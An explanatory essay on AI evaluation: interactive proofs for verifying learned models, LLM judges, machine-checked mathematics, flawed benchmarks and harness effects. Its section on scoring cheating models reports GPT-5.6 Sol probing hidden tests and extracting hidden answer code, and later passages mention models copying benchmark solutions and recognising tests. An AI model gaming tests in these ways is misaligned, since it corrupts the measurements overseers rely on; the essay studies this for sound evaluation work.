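For many ordinary tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it, contrary to Grieser and colleagues' thesis that validation is no simpler than doing the job itself. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who is told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. A learned rule is harder to confirm because it gives an answer for every possible input. How much work the checking takes depends on what the makers claim about the rule.

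| Claim | What would settle it | Correct answers the validator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is not the target | One case it gets wrong | 1 |
| It is wrong on fewer than 1 case in 100 | Random cases without a mistake | 299, for 95 per cent confidence |
| It is the target, out of N possible rules | A teaching set | At most N − 1, sometimes only 2 |
| No other rule in the class does better | Usually nothing short | Often more for richer classes |
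| The learner finds every target in the class | A proof about its algorithm | No finite number is enough |

In the second row, checking already costs less than learning, since the test takes 299 cases however hard the rule was to find.

The fourth row matters when even the best available rule makes mistakes, for instance because some of the recorded answers are wrong. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who has supposedly collected good data and trained a good model, and a buyer who is invited to try it. The buyer can use a held-out test to measure how often the model is right, but not to find out whether another rule of the same kind would have done much better.

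### Buying a rule from an untrusted seller

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked how much data the buyer needs if the seller also has to argue for the rule. The seller is the prover, who may lie, and the buyer is the validator (these papers say "verifier"). Let opt be the lowest error rate of any rule in the class. A protocol must have two properties, each with a small probability of failure δ:

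- If the prover is honest, the validator accepts a rule with an error rate of at most opt + ε.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, the validator does not accept a rule with a higher error rate than that.

The validator could always ignore the prover and learn the rule alone. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes the aim as a protocol in which the validator needs fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn the rule alone.

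Thresholds show how a prover can give evidence that nothing much better exists. Suppose each rule is a threshold between 1 and 100, as before, but some of the labels are wrong. The prover offers the threshold 37 and makes two statements about the data:

1. In 4 per cent of cases, the number is below 37 but the correct label is "accept".
2. In another 4 per cent, the number is 37 or more but the correct label is "reject".

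The rule is wrong in exactly these cases, so its error rate is 8 per cent. Any higher threshold still gets the first group wrong, and any lower one the second, so no threshold has an error rate below 4 per cent. The validator can therefore establish that the offered rule makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best one by estimating only two frequencies. This guarantee is weaker than opt + ε, but it covers every threshold, and the validator doesn't have to test any of the others.

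With a single threshold, checking needs only slightly fewer examples than learning. The gap is larger if a laboratory runs *d* = 10,000 kinds of blood test, each with its own threshold for an abnormal result. A learner has to see results from most of the kinds, so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to *d*. A prover can supply all the thresholds, along with a table showing what share of cases falls into each combination of test kind, side of the threshold, and normal or abnormal label. If the table is accurate, adding up its entries gives the error rate and the lower bound, as with a single threshold. The validator only has to check that the table matches the real distribution, and the number of cases this takes grows roughly as √*d*.

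The square root comes from counting coincidences. Suppose a table has a million entries and the prover says they are all equally common. Among 5,000 random cases, about 12 or 13 pairs should share an entry. If half the entries never occurred and the rest were twice as common, there would be about 25 such pairs. The 5,000 cases touch at most half a per cent of the table, far too little to learn it from, but they are usually enough to expose the false claim. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* proves that, in general, validating a rule with a prover's help is closely related to testing whether data come from a stated distribution.

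### When a prover cannot help much

A dishonest prover can exploit the fact that some problems really are hopeless. One example is learning a rule over the 1,024 binary strings of length 10 when every possible labelling is allowed.

1. In one world, each verdict is a fresh coin toss every time a string turns up. Every rule is then wrong half the time. An honest prover can only offer some arbitrary rule, such as "accept everything", and say that nothing does better. The validator has to accept it.
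2. In another world, someone tossed a coin once for each string and fixed its verdict for good. A perfect rule exists, and "accept everything" is wrong on about half the strings.
3. A dishonest prover in the second world can behave exactly like the honest one in the first.
4. The validator can tell the worlds apart only if a string turns up twice, because then its verdicts can be compared. Ten random strings are all different about 96 per cent of the time.
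5. With ten examples, the validator will therefore usually accept the bad rule as well.

For *d* strings, a repeat becomes likely only after about √*d* examples, so no protocol for this class can use many fewer. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which validating takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, so the prover is almost no help.

A prover may have better data than the validator, rather than more of it. For example, a rule might look at a secret subset of many yes-or-no features and accept if an odd number of them are "yes". If the labels are noisy and the examples arrive at random, nobody knows a fast way to find the subset, but a learner that can choose its own inputs finds it easily. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for functions that a small number of such rules can describe, in which the prover can choose inputs and the validator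 has only random examples. Roughly, the validator runs the search itself and sends the prover the inputs it needs labeled, mixed with random examples whose labels it already knows. Each input looks random on its own, so a prover who lies often enough to matter will probably be caught.

Later protocols need even less from the validator. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) includes one for rules that depend on only *k* of the available features, in which the validator needs about 2ᵏ random examples, however many features there are in total. *Refereed Learning* (2025) adds a second prover who disagrees with the first, and someone has to guarantee that one of them is honest. The validator must choose the better of two models without knowing how they were trained. If the provers give different answers for some case, looking up that case reveals which of them is lying. With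 the target and the rival, for instance, one prover would point to *aab*, and the validator would look up its verdict. The paper's main protocol needs only one look-up.

### Models that prove their answers

All these protocols concern a rule's average performance. A user who asks one question wants to know whether the answer to that question is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give a proof with each answer, which a simple program then checks. One of their tasks is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a proof consists of two more numbers, −1 and 3. The program checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

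84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6, and no common divisor can be larger.

A small transformer with ordinary training nearly always found the right divisor but gave no proofs. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it gave a valid proof for about 60 per cent of new pairs. Further training with the checker's verdicts as a reward raised this to 78 per cent, and training on examples with the intermediate steps written out gave 96 per cent. The model had become slightly less accurate, but a valid proof, unlike an accuracy figure, guarantees that an answer is right, even if the pair is unlike anything in the training data. An answer without a valid proof may still be right.

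This works because the question is defined in terms a program can use. Nobody has a comparable way to prove whether an e-mail is spam, and a learner can't prove that its rule classifies the string *aab* correctly unless the checker knows something about the target.

### AI models as judges

When there is no proof to check, developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), they now use these grades to compare models, filter synthetic training data and provide rewards in training.

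A judge with known habits does not have to be perfect. Suppose it passes 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If it passes 78 per cent of a model's answers, the model's accuracy *p* must satisfy

0.78 = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*),

which gives 80 per cent. The weak point is the 30 per cent. If a newer model makes more convincing mistakes and the judge passes half of them, the same 78 per cent means an accuracy of only 70 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. Someone still has to find out what the rates are, which takes correct answers from another source.

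Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels a judge can save if the validator uses some labels to correct its bias. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the answer is at most half. Questions with two possible answers show why:

1. A model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The judge is equally good and, in the best case, makes its 100 mistakes on other questions.
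2. The judge marks the model wrong whenever they disagree, which happens 200 times.
3. In half of these cases the model is wrong, and in the other half the judge is. A disagreement is therefore no better than a coin toss for telling who made the mistake.
4. Agreement does show that the model was right, so the judge's marks remove part of the uncertainty. The variance per human label falls from 0.09 to 0.05, and 56 labels do the work of 100.

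If both were more accurate, the number of labels needed would approach 50 but never go below it. Dorner and colleagues found smaller reductions in their experiments than this limit allows. A judge that was wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions could reduce the 100 labels to about 10, but a newly released model may well be better than every available judge.

The calculation assumes people label randomly chosen questions. In the example, labelling only the disagreements would take about a ninth as many labels as usual, because the judge and the model are never wrong together. Real models often share mistakes, and a validator who checks only the disagreements misses all of these shared mistakes.

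Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges can grade questions they cannot answer. They had people mark 1,200 model responses as correct or not, and compared these marks with the judges'. A judge's ability to grade responses to a question was closely tied to its ability to answer that question. A judge could agree well with the human graders overall and still agree poorly on the questions it got wrong. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. With good reference answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with answers written by a model. Both models are now old, and current judges can answer many more questions, but the models they grade have improved too.

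Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. Ambiguous questions may have no single right rating. The usual practice is to combine several people's ratings into one "correct" rating and choose the judge that agrees with it most. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that this can select a judge up to 34 per cent worse than one chosen by other methods.

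There is also evidence that a weaker judge can do better with the right help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about a story they could not read. Two copies of a stronger model, which could read it, argued for opposite answers. The debates raised model judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent and human judges' from 60 to 88 per cent. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that each quotation was genuine, so the judges had some evidence that did not depend on trusting either side. *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys a similar change in AI judges, from models that only read an answer before giving a verdict to systems that also carry out explicit checks.

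### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics suits a weak checker best, because its claims can be completely precise and come with proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing new results from an internal model, many with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*,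 put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent.

The warning proved right within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

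Checking the remaining manuscripts by hand is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some would contain errors that might be serious. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which were the majority. A group of mathematicians who had advised OpenAI on the release stressed that their advice was not an endorsement of the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

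Even a valid Lean proof may prove the wrong thing. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula can have an unintended meaning. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An expert still has to read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof. One of the most important results restricts where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, can be zero. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. Human experts have also worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

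A much larger test came in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, which he had found with the AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, a joint statement certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions that the proof had met:

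1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

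Experts had to judge the first condition, and programs could check the rest. A prover can also cheat by adding a convenient assumption as an axiom. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarises Sutherland's records, which show that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers could conceivably be faulty, but all of them would have to miss the same error. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

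Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. The machine-checked proof had nearly 20,000 lines for every page of Masullo's draft, but checking it took about a day. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Masullo had not finished writing.

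Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that the mathematician James Maynard distinguished establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

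### Is checking as hard as doing the job?

Validation can be far easier than doing the job: the Lean kernel can check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that it could never have found. Grieser and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because their expert has to judge whatever program the learner returns, without a proof. The kernel can reject any argument whose steps it cannot check, even if the conclusion is true, which leaves much of the work to the prover. Mediafax reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents needed about 88 hours to solve another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to write and check the Lean version.

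The thesis is most nearly true when a judge receives an answer without a proof. Krumdick and colleagues' judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, which is roughly what the thesis predicts. But a small model given a reference answer judged better than a large one, and Khan and colleagues' judges improved when each side could quote the story. In both experiments, the weaker judge succeeded by comparing the answer with something it had reason to trust.

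Checking a model's proofs also does not validate the model. Each accepted proof settles one theorem, but a claim about the model concerns how often it will be right on new problems. To judge that, outsiders would also need to see its failures. OpenAI's release covered 372 of roughly 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI also said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model and reproduce its results.

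## What is being tested when the learner is a general-purpose AI system?

When Dötsch and colleagues tested FIND, they could state the class of targets, the learner and the criterion of success exactly. A claim that a general-purpose model can "reason", "write software" or "do research" leaves all three partly open, and the people who build the test have to specify the rest. Even if outsiders could run OpenAI's mathematical model, for example, they would still have to decide what "doing research" means before they could test whether the model does it.

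| Part of the problem | Test of FIND | Test of whether a model can write software |
|---|---|---|
| Class of targets | Containment decision lists | The tasks that the test's makers collected, with their answer keys |
| Learner | One published algorithm | A model, the software around it, and a limit on time or money |
| Criterion of success | The learned list accepts the same strings as the target | The finished work passes certain checks without breaking certain rules |

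A language model is itself a rule that a training algorithm has learned, so most tests of models test a learned rule. Some also treat the model as a learner, for instance by asking it to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. In both kinds of test, details that the claim doesn't specify can change the score a great deal.

### Faulty answer keys

Suppose someone who believed the rival was correct wrote the answer key for the eight strings of length 3. The key would wrongly list *aab* as "reject", so the target would score 87.5 per cent and the rival 100. If a rule scored higher than the target, that would only show that it makes the same mistake as the key.

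Something similar happened with SWE-bench Pro, the test that OpenAI recommended after giving up on SWE-bench Verified. Like its predecessor, it takes its tasks from the history of real software projects and uses hidden tests to check a model's work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The audit had three parts:

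1. An automatic filter looked at the instructions, the hidden tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents with access to the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public set.
3. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task. Their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent.

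Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

Most of the faults penalise correct work. Some hidden tests require details that are not in the instructions, some instructions omit a requirement that nobody could reasonably guess, and some point towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests check too little and pass an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1 per cent. An audit by the agents alone would have missed many of the faults that inflate a model's score.

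To see how such faults limit the score, let *r* be the share of tasks that reject everything, *w* the share that accept everything, and *a* a model's accuracy on the sound tasks. Its score is then

(1 − *r* − *w*)*a* + *w*.

According to the engineers' figures, *w* is about 9 per cent and *r* about 25 per cent. A perfect programmer would score 75 per cent. A model that solves 90 per cent of the sound tasks would score 68 per cent, and one that solves 80 per cent would score 62 per cent. The faults therefore also shrink the difference between the two models.

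Yet the best models had reached 80.3 per cent, up from 23.3 per cent eight months earlier. This is possible because even a strict test passes solutions that match the original programmer's, whether by chance or from memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Scores above about 75 per cent are therefore hard to interpret as programming ability, although the faults alone cannot explain such a large rise unless copying was very common.

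FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had even more errors. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, and a model scores a point only if its answer matches the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If the key was wrong for a third of them, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored about 67 per cent, and readers might have concluded that the other third were too hard.

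The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The old test had therefore ranked the models fairly well, but its scores were a poor measure of how much of the mathematics they could do.

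Epoch AI could repair most of the faulty problems because a mathematical question usually has one right answer, which more careful work can find. When a programming task's instructions allow several behaviours, there is no single right answer to find, so someone has to decide what the task should have been, which in effect creates a new task.

### The software around the model

A language model needs other software to play a game or edit a program. This software, called a harness, sends the model its input, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember from earlier steps. A claim about "the model" usually doesn't mention the harness.

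Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model at the time under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

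| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Most people quoted the highest figure in each column. The 62.7 per cent measures how well GPT-6 Astra plays with the same simple interface as every other company's model, while the 99.9 per cent measures how well it plays with memory features OpenAI designed for it. Changing the harness made more difference than changing the reasoning effort, since the model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

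The right figure depends on the claim. To compare models from different companies, a validator needs the same harness for all of them, or the best available harness for each. A customer who will use OpenAI's own software wants to know what the model and that software can do together. The adapter is also closer to the human tests in one respect, because people don't forget their earlier thoughts between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future system with general intelligence to be able to manage with the Standard harness.

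Many readers saw the 99.9 per cent next to a score of 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had got this wrong itself. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, still a very large improvement. OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem before Astra's release in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's results. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first.

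The system being tested can also include tools. In another harness, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote its own programs for each game, including one to navigate a maze and another to predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with the human results because the human players had no such tools.

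### Scoring a model that cheats

The evaluation nonprofit METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Its researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

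P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is called the 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. How long the model itself works on them is a different matter, and it is usually faster.

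The curve averages over tasks that can differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

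| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The same runs can give different results depending on how the validator counts cheating. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times, solving it four times, failing three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the validator excludes those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. By itself, this task would put the horizon below 20 hours under the first treatment and above it under the other two.

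Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated measures something different. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard practice, measures how often the model solves the task within the rules. This may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass by any means, which could be what matters to someone worried about computer break-ins. Leaving those runs out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look better than it is.

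METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. They depend not only on how cheating is treated but also on whether METR detected it, since a missed case counts as a success. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced different figures.

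It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This judgement is reasonable, but it would have been less useful if the model really had jumped far beyond the trend.

### Scores at the top of the range

METR has trouble measuring the strongest models partly because it has too few long tasks. In January 2026 it had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If β is 1, a model with a 100-hour horizon should solve 86 per cent of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 200-hour horizon should solve 93 per cent. Even if all 31 tasks were 16 hours long, the margin of error around a 90 per cent success rate would be about 11 points, too wide to distinguish the two models. METR therefore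 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more when a model solves almost all the tasks. A correction that METR (2026) described in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on older ones.

A perfect score shows that a model can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more it can do. It also doesn't show which of two models is better if both get everything right. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported results for its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra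 succeeded in all 11 attempts it was able to finish, so their success rates don't show which is better. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that their median costs still differ, at $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one.

Twelve successes in a row give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent, but they provide no comparable bound for other networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside, and a real attacker would also have to gain that access and avoid detection. The institute described the results as a minimum, which is right for attacks that start with this access but not for attacks from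 outside.

Extending the range helps only until the models catch up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. Models were still improving quickly on tasks whose answers a program can check. They did less well when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments or to design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. These tasks leave more room to measure improvement, but people have to grade them, which makes it harder to state exactly what counts as success.

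Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour in use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Making the claim precise enough to test

Psychologists have faced a similar problem for much longer, because they can't directly observe qualities such as intelligence or anxiety, which they call constructs. A test has construct validity if there are good grounds for interpreting its scores as a measure of the construct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed stating how a construct should relate to things people can observe, then checking whether the scores behave accordingly. For example, if a test measures research ability, models with higher scores should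 also do better research on other problems, with other harnesses and when judged by other graders.

Bean and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks. They recommend that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, and explain why success on those tasks is evidence of it. Some organisations already follow part of this advice. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them. METR explains that its human times are closer to those of a new employee or an outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write programming tasks for testing, instead of taking them from project histories.

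With such details, "GPT-6 Astra can reason" might become "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort". Other people can check the second claim and know what result would refute it.

The objection is that few people care about the precise claim. METR had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research, and no statement about 228 software tasks could settle that, however carefully worded. Precision can simply move the uncertainty from the test to how its result should inform the decision.

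Cronbach and Meehl would test that step too, and the evidence so far suggests caution. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. In METR's earlier work, models also did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its general index of model capabilities.

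In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons greatly overestimate how long a research task models can handle in practice, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so the disagreement is mainly about forecasts that extend its curve to ordinary research. But measurements from a company's internal data also depend on someone choosing which work to count, what help the model gets and when a result is good enough, and outsiders usually cannot repeat those measurements.
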